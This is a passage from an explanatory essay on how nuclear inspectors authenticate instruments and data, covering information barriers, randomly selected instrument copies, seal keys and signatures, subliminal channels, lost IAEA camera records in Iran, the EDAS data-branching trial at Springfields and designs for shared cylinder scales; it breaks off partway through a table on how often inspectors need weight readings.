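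Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the Trilateral Initiative, describes in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) how the three parties considered every measurement method they could think of and concluded that each one could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. So they decided to hide the data behind an "information barrier", a combination of shielding, electronics and procedures that lets out only an agreed answer.

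*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) explains how the system was meant to work. Detectors inside a shielded enclosure measure neutrons and gamma rays. A computer then checks whether the container holds plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as it is in weapons material, and whether the amount of plutonium exceeds an agreed threshold. The inspector sees only a yes or no for each. If anyone breaks in during a secret measurement, a "security watchdog" cuts the power, which erases the data from the computer's memory.

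The barrier also hides almost everything an inspector would use to authenticate the instrument. According to Shea, each country would have to build the instruments used on its territory and certify that they could not leak secrets. This ruled out the IAEA's normal authentication methods, and Shea called authentication the agency's most challenging task. MacArthur (2014) asks in *Warhead Confirmation*, a Los Alamos presentation, "Why should the monitors believe the red/green lights?"

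Reference standards were less helpful than usual. The best ones would have come from the plutonium in the store, but inspectors could not verify those without learning secrets. The host could offer only unclassified material, which might be very different from what was in the containers. A correct result on this material is evidence that the instrument works, but leaves some doubt about how the instrument would respond to a warhead component.

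The designers tried to narrow that gap with two modes of operation. In open mode, with unclassified material inside, an inspector could see all the data. In secure mode, only the yes-or-no lights would work. The measuring equipment received no signal indicating which mode it was in, so what the inspector saw in open mode should have been a good guide to how the equipment behaved in secure mode.

Langner and colleagues report that two American prototypes, shown in 1999 and 2000, had intermittent faults that occurred in secure mode but not in open mode. The engineers spent a long time searching for the causes because diagnostic information was available only in open mode. The faults show that separating the two functions in the design did not guarantee the same performance in both modes. Nothing suggests that anyone had tampered with the prototypes, but an inspector would have found it hard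 to tell an accidental fault from a deliberate one.

Langner and colleagues suggested letting the host read error codes on its own display, through a one-way link that would prevent it from sending anything back. They also proposed a device that imitates a detector's electrical pulses, so that inspectors could test the electronics without relying on the host's plutonium. This device would not test the detectors themselves.

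The initiative ended before the IAEA could begin such inspections. Shea later recalled that new governments in both countries decided to "call it a success, and walk away". Technical work continued, and scientists demonstrated a prototype built in Russia in 2009. The United Kingdom and Norway began developing a simpler and cheaper barrier together in 2007, according to the UK government (2010).

### Choosing units at random

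Part of the problem is that the host and the inspectors each want the last private look at the instrument, and only one of them can have it. The host wants to make sure that the inspectors have not added a way to extract secrets, and the inspectors want to make sure that the host has not altered its results.

In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) propose that the two sides design the instrument together and that the host certify several copies. The inspectors then choose one copy at random for the measurement and take one or more others home, where they can dismantle them. The host can release these copies because they have never measured anything secret. It does not know in advance which copy the inspectors will use, so any copy it alters may end up in their laboratory.

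How much confidence this gives depends on the numbers. Suppose that the host supplies N units and has altered k of them, and that the inspectors examine n. The chance that they miss every altered unit is

P(miss) = C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things from a. The top line counts the selections that contain only sound units, and the bottom line counts all possible selections. With 20 units, 2 of them altered and 5 examined, there are 8,568 selections of sound units out of 15,504. The inspectors would miss both altered units about 55 per cent of the time.

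| Altered units out of 20 | Chance of missing all, 5 examined | 10 examined | 15 examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 55% | 24% | 5% |
| 5 | 19% | 1.6% | less than 0.01% |

These odds are poor when the plant will use every unit the inspectors leave behind, as with a set of cameras. To cut the chance of missing two altered units to below 5 per cent, the inspectors would have to dismantle 16 of the 20.

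The inspectors' odds are better when only one unit goes into use, as in MacArthur and colleagues' scheme, because the host succeeds only if the inspectors happen to choose an altered unit for the measurement and find none in the laboratory. If the host alters two of the 20 units, the inspectors have a 2 in 20 chance of choosing one of them for the measurement. The other is then among the remaining 19, and examining five of those would miss it 14 times in 19, so the host's overall chance of success is about 7 per cent. Altering three units raises that to 8 per cent, the highest the host can achieve, but carries a 60 per cent risk that the laboratory will receive at least one of them. Few governments would like those odds if exposure had consequences for them.

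The calculation assumes that the inspectors always recognize an altered unit. If they recognize one only half the time, the chance of detecting two altered units with five examinations falls from 45 per cent to less than 25 per cent. The calculation also assumes that nobody swaps a unit after the choice. Both sides therefore have to guard the chosen instrument until the measurement, and the inspectors have to guard the other copies until they are home. MacArthur and colleagues admit that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive, and that its practical side is not well understood.

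They also assume that both countries want the agreement to work. Under many treaties each side inspects the other, so a host that abuses its position can expect the same treatment in return. The IAEA cannot rely on that restraint, because the states it inspects do not inspect it.

Random selection does not protect against a flaw that every unit shares. If all 20 units are altered, k equals N and the formula gives a zero chance of missing them, because any unit the inspectors pick will contain the flaw. But the inspectors may still not notice it. Comparing the units will not reveal the flaw, since they all match, and repeating a method that cannot detect it on fifteen units will not help. Inspectors would be more likely to find a shared flaw through one very thorough examination than through fifteen routine ones.

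The inspectors need something independent to compare the units with. MacArthur and colleagues propose using the joint design, with each side keeping an identical reference copy. They would also bar either side from including a "black box", meaning any part that the other does not fully understand. A custom chip that only its manufacturer could read would break that rule, and examining more copies would not help.

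## Signing the data and keeping hold of it

Even when an instrument passes every check and its seal is intact, its readings often reach inspectors over cables and computers that belong to the operator. Data authentication protects the readings in transit. Tolk and Zendel expect it to show where the data came from, that nobody has changed them, and that the sensor collected them in the right period. It cannot guarantee that the data will arrive or that anyone will keep them.

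### Who holds the key

For example, Sandia developed a battery-powered seal for the IAEA called the Remotely Monitored Sealing Array, which secures a container with a loop of optical fibre. Opening the container breaks the loop, and the seal sends a message through the operator's building and over the internet to the inspectorate. *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, by Coram, Hymel and colleagues, describes four generations of the design, which differ in how they handle cryptographic keys.

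The first generation uses a shared key. The device combines each message with the key, which is a secret number, to produce a short code, and sends the code with the message. The inspectorate has a copy of the key, so it can repeat the calculation and compare the codes. If the operator has changed anything in the message, the codes will not match.

The weakness is that anyone with a copy of the key can produce a valid code. Staff load the key into the device by hand and separately into the inspectorate's computer, so a thief has several chances to steal it. An inspectorate with 1,000 seals has 2,000 keys to protect and track, because each seal also has a second key for encryption.

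The inspectorate could forge a message too. If it accused a state of opening a container, the state could reply that the inspectorate had written the message itself, and the code would not prove otherwise.

In the second generation, the device creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one inside. To sign a message, it computes a hash of the message and encrypts that hash with the private key. Anyone who has the public key can check the signature, but even the most powerful computers would take decades to work out the private key from the public one. If the device detects tampering, it destroys its private key and signs with a default key instead. An inspectorate that receives a message signed with the default key therefore knows that someone may have opened the device.

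The inspectorate can no longer forge a message, which makes the signature useful in a dispute. The IAEA wants the same property, called non-repudiation, for operators' declarations, so that an operator cannot later deny having made one.

The inspectorate has to know that it has the right public key. If the device sends its public key over the operator's network, the operator can replace it with one of its own. The operator can then change each message in transit and sign it again, and the inspectorate will find every signature valid. Encryption makes this attack much harder, unless the operator has also stolen the encryption key.

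Coram and colleagues' third generation solves this with a "signing authority", a separate device that the inspectorate controls. Staff set up the seal in a secure place, such as the inspectorate's headquarters, where the authority signs the seal's public key. The seal can later send its key and this signature over an untrusted network, and the operator cannot substitute a different key without detection. The inspectorate must protect the authority's own signing key especially well, because whoever controls the authority decides which devices count as genuine. For the keys in AI chips, the chipmaker usually has that control.

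| Arrangement | Who can forge a valid message |
|---|---|
| Shared key | Anyone with a copy, including the inspectorate |
| Public key sent over the operator's network | Anyone who extracts the private key or substitutes a false public key |
| Public key signed by the inspectorate's authority | Anyone who extracts the private key or controls the authority |

Shared keys still have advantages. They need much less computation, which matters for a battery that should last several years, and they work with simpler electronics, which inspectors can more easily examine for hidden features. All four generations use shared keys for encryption, but the fourth uses temporary key pairs to create new ones and then discards the pairs. An adversary who records the traffic and later extracts the device's permanent key could therefore sign new messages but still could not read the old ones.

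### Replayed and missing records

A signature does not prevent someone from reusing a genuine message. Suppose an operator records a seal's routine "closed" message on Monday, opens the container on Tuesday and sends Monday's message again. The signature is still valid because the device did sign that message. The IAEA's remedy is to include a counter or time value in the signed data so inspectors can recognize an old message.

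A counter also reveals missing messages. If messages 411, 412 and 414 arrive, 413 is missing, and the operator cannot renumber 414 without invalidating its signature. The gap does not show what the missing message contained or whether anyone deleted it, since radio interference could also have blocked it.

If the operator blocks every message after message 412, inspectors never receive a later number that would show a gap. They therefore need the device to send messages on a schedule or respond when their computer queries it. How soon they notice that messages have stopped depends on how often they check. According to the IAEA's 2011 handbook, staff review the condition of remotely monitored equipment daily, although a review may be up to three working days late.

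An operator who could change a device's clock might get it to sign today's measurement with yesterday's date. The IAEA therefore requires authentication of both a sensor's readings and the remote commands that set its date and time.

### A valid signature on a wrong reading

A signature shows only that the data was signed with a particular device's key. If an operator hides a neutron source beside a canister, the detector's signature is still valid even though the sensor's reading is misleading.

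*Louisiana Enrichment Services Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plant Authentication Issues* (Damico, 2011) gives examples from the scales that weigh uranium cylinders. Someone can press on the platform, or a draught from a fan can disturb the reading. The weight of the empty cylinder, called the tare, is another weak point, because the plant subtracts it to find the weight of the uranium. Suppose the recorded tare is 600 kilograms and someone attaches 20 kilograms of steel to the cylinder. If the scale then reads 2,800 kilograms, the reading is correct and its signature is valid, but the plant will calculate 2,200 kilograms of uranium when the cylinder contains only 2,180.

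Signing cannot prevent tricks like these, which happen before the sensor takes its reading. It can protect data only after the device signs them, so Tolk and colleagues want devices to sign data as close to the sensor as possible, and always before the data leave a tamper-indicating enclosure. Signed data can then travel through unprotected cables, and in many cases the computers that store them need no seals. The Enhanced Data Authentication System, which copies readings from an operator's instrument, also signs the data at the point where it copies them.

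### Sensors on the other side's soil

Sandia National Laboratories' data authentication methods grew out of its work on verifying limits on nuclear testing. Its *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989) explains that distant seismometers may miss an underground explosion if it is small or if the testers muffle it by setting it off in a cavity. To verify a complete ban, a network would need stations 100 to 1,000 kilometres apart, so some would have to be inside the United States or the Soviet Union. In the late 1970s, Sandia built an unattended station for this purpose in less than 18 months.

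The monitoring country had to worry that the host country, where the station stood, would replace the record of an explosion with one of quiet ground. The host wanted to read every message because the station might send out intelligence along with the seismic data. Ordinary encryption would have made the data unreadable to the host.

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, worked on a way to satisfy both. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, describes a system that authenticates messages without keeping them secret. The station adds an expected pattern to each message and encrypts the whole. For example, it might add 16 zeros to a 48-bit message. A forger who doesn't have the encryption key can only guess at a 64-bit cipher, and the chance that it will decrypt to something ending in 16 zeros is

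2⁴⁸ / 2⁶⁴ = 1 in 65,536

If the same key encrypts and decrypts messages, the host cannot have it in advance, because the host could then forge them. The monitoring country can hand over the key after each exchange, but until then the host has to trust that the message contains only the agreed data. If the keys are different, the host can get the decryption key beforehand and read each message before passing it on, but cannot forge one.

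Simmons then showed how the monitoring country could cheat. Suppose the station secretly has two encryption keys, and the host's decryption key turns the output of either one into the same message. The host sees an ordinary seismic reading, but the intended recipient can work out which key the station used. If they have agreed that one key means 0 and the other means 1, each reading carries a hidden bit. Simmons called this a "subliminal channel".

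Digital signatures left room for much longer hidden messages. In a scheme devised by Taher ElGamal, the signer has a secret key u and chooses a new random number r for each message m. The signer calculates a number x from r, then finds y so that

m = ux + ry (mod p − 1)

Here p is a public prime number, and "mod p − 1" means only the remainder after division by p − 1 matters. The signer sends m, x and y. Simmons used the hidden message in place of the random number r. Anyone can still verify the signature, but only someone who knows u can recover r.

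In a toy example, p = 23, u = 7 and m = 13. If the hidden message is 3, the scheme can produce x = 10 and y = 3. The recipient recovers the message by finding the value of r for which 70 + 3r leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 22, which is 3. In practice the numbers are enormous, and the hidden message can be about as long as the visible one.

The drawback of this version for the cheats is that u is also the signing key, so a recipient who can read the hidden messages can forge the station's signatures. A host might therefore be reassured if the station created its own key and never released it, but would have trouble confirming that in a device the other side had built.

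The idea of the "host" came from test-ban verification, but *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the discovery of hidden content to a different proposal. In 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles were in a field of 1,000 silos without revealing which silos held them. The plan required signatures that the Soviet Union could verify and the United States could not forge. The first hidden channels could carry only a couple of bits, but ten bits are enough to identify one silo in a thousand, so a few messages could have revealed a missile's location. By 1998 a single signature could potentially conceal a couple of hundred bits.

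Sandia also worked on preventing forgery. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* proposes linking two or more authentication channels so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. All the parties would have to collude to forge a record undetected, and an outside arbiter could be confident that the data were authentic. The paper calls this a complete technical solution, but it assumes that the only way to deceive is to manipulate the data. It does not cover a host that disturbs the ground around the seismometer.

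States under IAEA safeguards have accepted less than Simmons's host wanted. The IAEA's policy on remote monitoring gives them the right to know what kind of information leaves the country. The agency encrypts data in transit, as agreed with the state, partly to protect the state's secrets from outsiders. A state that cannot decrypt the messages must rely on its examination of the equipment to be sure they contain only what the IAEA says they do.

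### Signed seals in the operator's database

The United States, by contrast, used seals whose messages anyone could read at K-Area, a former reactor building at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The building stores plutonium that the country no longer needs for weapons. *Cost Effective Measures for Meeting International Atomic Energy Agency Requirements* (Smith and Ferris, 2000) describes plans for about 3,000 drums, each holding roughly 4.4 kilograms, for a total of about 13 tonnes, or some 1,650 significant quantities.

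Safety rules prohibited opening the drums in the building, so inspectors would have to measure them from outside and then rely on seals and cameras. *Proposed Verification Regime for the K-Area Material Storage Facility* (Puckett, Nicholas and colleagues, 1999) recommended sharing as much equipment as possible to save money and reduce radiation exposure.

The shared seal was the T-1, a fibre-optic device that communicates by radio. *Update on Monitoring Technologies for International Safeguards and Fissile Material Verification* (Smathers, Glidewell and colleagues, 1999) explains that every message has a date, a time and a signature, and that the seal can reveal when messages have been lost. The seal also stores its latest 100 events, so inspectors may be able to recover a missing one. An operator could try to overwrite an event by causing a hundred more, but that many messages would look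 suspicious.

Each T-1 had its own shared key, which the IAEA could generate and control. This put the operator at a disadvantage, because it could read the messages but could not check their signatures without the key. If the IAEA shared the key, however, the operator could forge messages. A public-key signature would have let both sides check the messages without letting either forge them. The IAEA and the United States still used the T-1 jointly at K-Area, as Schoeneman (2009) confirms in *Development of International Safeguards Technologies Through Commercial Partnership*.

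The signature could show when a particular seal had closed, but not which drum it was on. Under the 1999 plan, the operator would scan bar codes on the seal and the drum while an IAEA camera recorded the work. After measuring the drums, staff would fasten five of them to a pallet, put another seal around the group and remove the individual seals. Inspectors would need the camera recordings to be confident that nobody had switched a drum.

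The data took an unusual route afterwards. According to Damico, the operator's own system processed the IAEA's seal messages and stored them in the same database as the plant's data. The operator's software then picked out the IAEA's messages, formatted them and passed them to an IAEA computer on the site, which sent them to headquarters.

Because the seals signed their messages, the IAEA did not have to trust the operator's database or software to leave them unchanged. An altered message would fail the signature check, and a deleted one would leave a gap in the message and event counters. The software still had to preserve exactly what each seal had signed, since even an innocent change could make a genuine message fail the check.

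Damico compares K-Area with a draft plan for a uranium enrichment plant run by Louisiana Enrichment Services. There, too, the operator's software would select data for the IAEA, but unlike at K-Area, the data would not be authenticated at the sensor. The IAEA would therefore have had to trust the software to deliver all the agreed data. Damico also warns that the plant's existing systems probably could not carry signed data, and that the IAEA might need a separate transmission path.

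Signed seals have not replaced inspection visits at K-Area. Savannah River National Laboratory (2020) reports that IAEA inspectors had been going there for almost twenty years and still verified the inventory annually. By then the building housed glovebox work as well as storage, and managing staff radiation exposure during inspections was becoming harder.

### The recordings that stayed in Iran

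K-Area's arrangement depended on the operator continuing to pass on the data. A counter can show that records are missing, but inspectors also need to get the records, or at least be sure that they will survive. Even a perfect signature can't ensure either, because both depend on who has custody of the data.

The IAEA has faced this problem in Iran since 2021. On 23 February of that year, Iran stopped applying the additional monitoring measures it had accepted under its 2015 nuclear agreement with world powers. Two days earlier, it had reached a temporary understanding with the IAEA that the agency's equipment would continue recording at certain sites, but Iran would keep the recordings. Iranian officials said they would hand the recordings over if the United States lifted its sanctions, and erase them if it did not.

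The understanding expired in June. In September 2021 the two sides agreed that inspectors could service the cameras and replace their storage media, and that the used media would stay in Iran under joint seals. The seals could show the IAEA whether Iran had opened the store, and signatures could show whether anyone had altered the files, but inspectors still could not watch the recordings.

A signature cannot recover lost data, and some of the IAEA's data from Iran may have been lost. In June 2021 an attack damaged a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts, and Iran removed the IAEA's four cameras. One had been destroyed, and its recording medium was missing when inspectors examined the remains.

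In June 2022 the IAEA's Board of Governors criticized Iran for not explaining traces of uranium at undeclared sites, and Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, warned that within three or four weeks the agency would lose the ability to maintain continuity of knowledge. Even if Iran later released all the stored recordings, they would not cover the period after the cameras came down.

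By May 2025 the IAEA was reporting that it had lost, and could not restore, continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, certain centrifuge parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. At that point inspectors could still measure enriched uranium at declared plants under Iran's basic safeguards agreement, but they had no comparable way to count centrifuges that workshops had made without monitoring. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency also lost continuity of knowledge about the uranium at the affected sites.

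The safest arrangement is for equipment to send its data to the inspectorate as it records it. If a state will not let images leave the country, a camera could send a signed hash and a serial number for each file. The inspectorate would then know which files existed and could detect a substitute if the state later released the files. The inspectorate would still depend on the state to keep the originals.

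## Taking a copy of data from the operator's instrument

Inspectors depend less on an operator's stored records if they take their own copy of each reading as it leaves the instrument. Engineers call this branching. A small device on the operator's signal line duplicates the data and sends the copy to the inspectors, while the original continues to the control room.

Sandia built one such device, the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS), with Euratom's inspectorate and the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Thomas and Hymel (2016), in *AS41*, trace the project to a draft agreement between the US Department of Energy and Euratom in June 2006. The partners demonstrated the idea at the centre's Italian site in 2010 and finished a field trial in November 2015. The IAEA was interested too, and its research plan for 2012 to 2023 gave high urgency to secure and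 minimally intrusive ways of using operators' instruments.

### What each side needs

The project team first collected the inspectors' requirements and built a prototype based on them, then turned to the operator's. *Enhanced Data Authentication System* (Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues) lists five requirements for each side.

Inspectors need the copy to be accurate, meaning identical to the original bit for bit. It must also be complete, including what the control room sends to the sensor as well as what the sensor sends back. A command that resets a scale to zero, for instance, affects every later weight. The copy must be authentic, so that inspectors know it came unchanged from the agreed point on the line, and confidential, so that outsiders cannot read it. Finally, it must be meaningful, which requires inspectors to interpret the data as the operator does. A perfect copy of the word "off"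 would mislead them if the operator had privately agreed with its staff that "off" means "on".

Above all, the operator requires the branch to be non-interfering, meaning that it never drops, delays or alters the operator's data. The branch must therefore also be fail-safe, leaving the operator's signal intact if the device breaks or loses power, and benign, giving inspectors no way to send anything into the plant's equipment. It must comply with any standards that apply to the instrument, which may be part of a safety system. The operator must also be able to bypass the branch at any time and for any reason by unplugging the device and reconnecting the original cable.

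Some of these requirements conflict. An operator who may bypass the branch at any time can also stop the copying at any time, so the inspectors' record will be complete only if they can tell when this happens.

### From the scale to the inspectors' computer

*Prototype Hardware and Software for the Secure Branching of Facility Instrumentation* (Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues) describes the version used in the field trial. It was a box measuring 9.5 by 6 by 4 centimetres, with a connector at each end for the operator's cable.

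The scale sends each weight to the box as a string of characters over a serial cable, an older type of connection that carries one bit at a time. The wires run straight through the box to a connector on the other side, so the weight reaches the operator's computer whether or not the box has power. Inside the box, a tap on each wire leads through a resistor to a receiver, which turns the voltages into ones and zeros. The resistor limits the current that can flow through the tap. The data then crosses an isolation barrier, which passes data in only one direction and has no electrical connection between its two sides. The barrier keeps a fault in the inspectors' electronics from reaching the operator's line and prevents inspectors from sending signals to the scale.

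On the other side of the barrier, a small commercial computer gathers the characters into packets. It is not programmed to interpret the characters, so it cannot recognize the end of a weight reading. It closes a packet when the packet reaches a set size or a set time has passed. Well-chosen limits keep each reading in one packet. Poor limits may split a reading across two, but the inspectors' computer can rejoin them.

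The box stamps each packet with the time, the box's identity number, a packet number and the direction the data were travelling. It then signs the packet with a private key that it generated itself, encrypts the result and sends it over a USB cable to the inspectors' computer. Software on that computer decrypts the packet, checks the signature and stores the data as one line in a text file. The characters are not interpreted until the next stage, when Euratom's data-review software, RADAR, reads the file. Between packets, the box sends a regular "heartbeat" message to show that it is still working.

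Before the trial, Sandia sent the box known data at speeds from 300 to 115,200 bits per second and compared every byte of the copy with the original. Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues report in *Testing the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* that the prototypes passed every test and that the team fixed all the software bugs it found. The testers also tried to push data from the box onto the operator's line, and none got through.

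One possible error could not be eliminated. The circuits that send and receive serial data keep time with separate clocks, and if the clocks drift apart, the receiver may misread a bit. The manufacturer estimated the chance at well below 1 per cent even in the worst case, and it never occurred in months of testing. A wrong bit in the last digit of a weight would hardly matter, but one in a bar code could turn a P into a Q and identify a different cylinder.

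Newer types of connection, such as Ethernet, correct errors by having the receiver send a request for the data to be retransmitted. A branch cannot send this request without transmitting on the operator's line. The requirement not to interfere thus limits how accurate the copy can be, and Thomas and colleagues conclude that the inspectorate and operator would have to negotiate a compromise.

### The Springfields trial

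The trial took place at Springfields, a Westinghouse nuclear fuel factory in north-west England. Cylinders of uranium hexafluoride (UF6), the compound that enrichment plants process, enter and leave through a portal where staff scan each cylinder's bar code and weigh it. The team put one box on the scanner's cable and another on the scale's cable.

Over nine months in 2015, the boxes copied 698 bar-code events and 663 weight events. *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* (Thomas, Hymel and colleagues) reports that every copy was correct when checked against the operator's own records. Euratom called the trial a full success, and the operator was satisfied that the boxes had not interfered with the plant.

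A perfect score in 663 attempts does not prove an error rate of zero. If the box miscopied each weight with probability p, and errors were independent of one another, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p) multiplied by itself 663 times. The highest error rate that would still give a clean record 5 per cent of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)⁶⁶³ = 0.05

which is p ≈ 0.0045. With 95 per cent confidence, then, the error rate was below about 0.45 per cent, or one weight in 220. Counting the bar codes too, on the assumption that both boxes were equally reliable, lowers the limit to 0.22 per cent.

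Assuming that errors are independent is optimistic, because a software fault that appeared only after a power cut, or only with an unusual bar code, would cause either no errors or a cluster of them. The 663 weights were also probably similar to one another, so they are weaker evidence of how the box would handle a different instrument.

The operator's records and the inspectors' copies came from the same cable, so their agreement shows only that the box copied the data correctly, whether or not the weights were true. The scale at Springfields sent its weight continuously to a weighing terminal, which passed on a reading only when the plant's system asked for one. The box copied the data after it left the terminal, at a point the team had agreed with the operator. If someone had programmed the terminal to subtract 20 kilograms from every weight, the trial would still have counted 663 correct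 copies. If staff had put a cylinder on the scale without asking for a reading, the inspectors would have received nothing.

Even a genuine weight is hard to interpret on its own. Before the trial, Thomas and colleagues pointed out that a single reading does not show whether a cylinder is arriving or leaving, whether it is full, or whether staff are weighing it for the second time. The trial recorded 35 more bar-code events than weight events, and inspectors cannot tell from the counts alone whether a cylinder was scanned twice or a weighing was missed.

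The data become more useful as cylinders return. A cylinder that weighs 14 tonnes at its first scan and 2.5 tonnes three weeks later presumably arrived full and left empty. From many such pairs, inspectors can estimate how much material the factory processes and which cylinders are inside it on a given day. The trial confirmed that they could combine the two data streams to do this. But a year of weights may reveal more than an operator wants to share, even if it does not mind sharing each one, and Thomas and colleagues advise both sides to work out in advance what the combined data could reveal.

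### Weaknesses of the prototype

The prototype would have been easy to defeat because its case was plastic, and anyone who opened it could try to extract the private key or change the software. The designers knew this and had left a tamper-indicating enclosure for later.

The box also could not detect when the operator's cable was disconnected. An operator could have used the bypass, which the requirements allowed, to weigh cylinders with the box out of the circuit. The box would have kept sending heartbeats but no weights, as it would on a day when nobody used the scale.

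The box also sent its public key to the inspectors' computer when the two connected, so an operator could have substituted another key, as with the early remotely monitored seals. Encryption would not necessarily have prevented this. The box and the computer agreed on an encryption key using Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a standard method that in its basic form does not verify who is at the other end. An operator between them could have agreed on one key with the box and another with the computer.

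*EDAS Technology and Commercialization* (Hymel and Thomas, 2016) describes two more problems. The box's clock reset whenever the power failed, but inspectors need accurate times to match a bar code with a weight. The box also did not monitor the unused wires in the operator's cable, so an operator could in principle have sent false weights along the wire that the box copied and the real ones along a spare.

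By December 2016 Sandia had built a new version that addressed these points. It reports a disconnected cable and any activity on unused wires. A battery keeps its clock running through power cuts, and the clock drifts by at most five parts per million, or about 13 seconds a month. The tamper detection follows the design of Sandia's remotely monitored seal and destroys the private key within about 50 millionths of a second. A new method of agreeing encryption keys protects against an attacker in the middle, but only if each end already has the other's genuine public key. Inspectors would therefore have to record a box's public key before the box left their custody. Parts for the new version cost about $370 in batches of ten, roughly $100 more than before.

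Sandia wanted a company to manufacture the system, and in 2016 it was in talks with suppliers familiar with safeguards, one of which was evaluating the device. Sandia applied for a full patent, *Non-intrusive data authentication systems and methods*, in November 2017, and the United States later granted it. In 2019 Finch and colleagues still listed EDAS among the existing systems that could be used in plants that pack spent fuel, but the only use they mentioned was the Springfields trial. More than a decade after the project began, EDAS seems to have been a proven prototype that no plant had adopted for routine use.

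The developers of EDAS intended it to complement inspectors' own instruments, not to replace them. *Function and Purpose of EDAS in a Safeguards Context* (Thomas, 2016) describes it as useful for explaining anomalies and for older plants with no room for a second scale. Thomas also suggests connecting it to the configuration port of safeguards equipment, where it could record any attempt to change the settings or firmware. This use avoids much of the difficulty of knowing whether the data are true, because inspectors want to know which commands passed along the cable, and a copy of the traffic shows that directly.

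### Three designs for a shared scale

At Springfields the inspectors received the weight only after the operator's electronics had calculated it. To rely less on those electronics, an inspectorate has to take its data from an earlier point. Damico compares three designs that differ in where the inspectors' part of the scale begins.

Most industrial scales rest on load cells, metal blocks that deform slightly under weight. Gauges on the metal turn the deformation into a small voltage, so the load cell is the scale's transducer. Electronics in a weight indicator then convert the voltage to kilograms.

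In Damico's first design, the operator and the inspectors share everything up to and including the indicator, and a splitter sends the indicator's output to both. This design is the easiest to install because it needs no change to the scale. But the inspectors have to trust the indicator, whose electronics are complex and often proprietary.

Damico notes that comparing the inspectors' output with the operator's cannot reveal manipulation before the split, because it affects both. If the two agree, inspectors know only that nobody changed either figure after the split. The Springfields comparison had the same limit.

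The second design splits the raw voltage instead, and gives the inspectors an indicator of their own. They no longer depend on the operator's calculation, but they still depend on its hardware. A load cell needs power to produce a signal, and the signal rises and falls with the supply voltage. For example, a cell that returns 2 thousandths of the supply voltage under full load returns 20 millivolts on a 10-volt supply. If the operator's indicator provides the power and the operator secretly lowers it to 9.9 volts, the cell returns 19.8 millivolts, and the inspectors' indicator will read 1 per cent low unless it also measures the supply. Damico warns that separate electronics can give inspectors a false sense of security. This design also requires tamper-indicating enclosures for the splitter and changes to the scale, so it adds cost without making the measurement independent.

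In the third design, the inspectors have their own transducer as well as their own electronics. The two transducers produce separate signals for the same cylinder, so the two weights will differ if someone alters the operator's load cell, power supply or indicator.

| Design | Tampering that the comparison would reveal | Tampering that could affect both readings |
|---|---|---|
| Split after the electronics | Changes to either output after the split | The indicator, load cells or platform |
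| Separate inspector electronics | Also changes to the operator's calculation | The load cells, their power supply or the platform |
| Separate inspector transducer | Also changes to the operator's load cells or their power supply | The platform or the cylinder |

According to Damico, the third design was rated the best of the three in a vulnerability review. It is also the most intrusive, since someone has to fit the extra transducer to an existing scale or persuade a manufacturer to change a standard model. Both transducers still share one platform, so pressing on it or adding steel to a cylinder will affect them equally.

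Later work followed the same principle as the third design. *Building Confidence in Approaches for Monitoring the Weight of UF6 Cylinders* (Whitaker and Garner, 2016) describes four ways to give inspectors an independent sensing element. One is to stack a second load cell with the operator's. Another is to use a single load cell with two sets of gauges, which should be easier to install but leaves both parties relying on the same piece of metal. The other two are load cells with built-in authentication and combinations of these approaches.

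### What a plant's load cells reveal

Operators have the most to keep secret at the plants where sharing weight readings would help inspectors most. An enrichment plant feeds uranium hexafluoride into centrifuges, which separate it into a product with more uranium-235 and a waste stream, called tails, with less. Cylinders at feed stations empty into the process while others at withdrawal stations fill up. Most modern stations weigh the cylinders with load cells, which the operator needs to run the plant.

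These load cells could help the IAEA detect undeclared enrichment, one of its hardest tasks at such a plant. Between inspections, an operator could connect a cylinder of undeclared uranium, enrich the uranium and remove the product. The accounts would still balance, because the material was never in them. But the cylinder would lose weight as it emptied, and the load cells under it would register the change.

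Operators worry about what else the weights would reveal. The falling weight of a feed cylinder shows how fast the plant is consuming uranium, and the weights at the withdrawal stations show how the centrifuges divide it. With a reading every few seconds, a specialist might learn how the centrifuges respond when the operator adjusts the flow. That could help a competitor, or a country trying to build its own centrifuges.

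The proposed remedy is a filter, software that releases only agreed types of data at agreed intervals. The draft plan for the Louisiana Enrichment Services plant, which Damico compared with K-Area, includes one. The plant is in New Mexico and has operated as URENCO USA since 2010, according to *Louisiana Energy Services (LES) Gas Centrifuge Facility*. Under the draft, the IAEA would periodically receive data from the plant's load cells, its accountancy scales and the mass spectrometers that measure enrichment. It would also receive "mailbox" declarations, which the operator submits as work proceeds so that inspectors can check them later without warning.

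The operator would probably write the filter, because the software would run on the operator's network. The operator and the IAEA would have to negotiate which data it released and how often. Damico calls the filter a key concern for both, because the operator needs to be sure that nothing secret gets through and the IAEA needs to be sure that nothing is missing.

### How often inspectors need a reading

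An interval that protects the operator may be too long for the inspectors. Garner and Whitaker's *A Monte Carlo Analysis of Weight Data* simulated a medium-sized enrichment plant to find how long the interval can be. Each year, the simulated plant uses 780 cylinders of natural uranium and fills 720 cylinders with product and 649 with tails.

The difficulty is recording each cylinder's weight exactly when it is full and again when it is empty. A feed cylinder in the model holds about 11.9 tonnes and takes three and a half days to empty, so it loses about 140 kilograms an hour. If the first reading that inspectors receive comes three hours after feeding begins, they will underestimate the full weight by more than 400 kilograms. Over a year, such errors add up to a false gap between the load-cell data and the plant's accounts, even when the operator is honest.

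| Time between readings | False gap per year, if hoses add no weight (kg of uranium-235) | If hoses add 7 kg |
|---|---|---|
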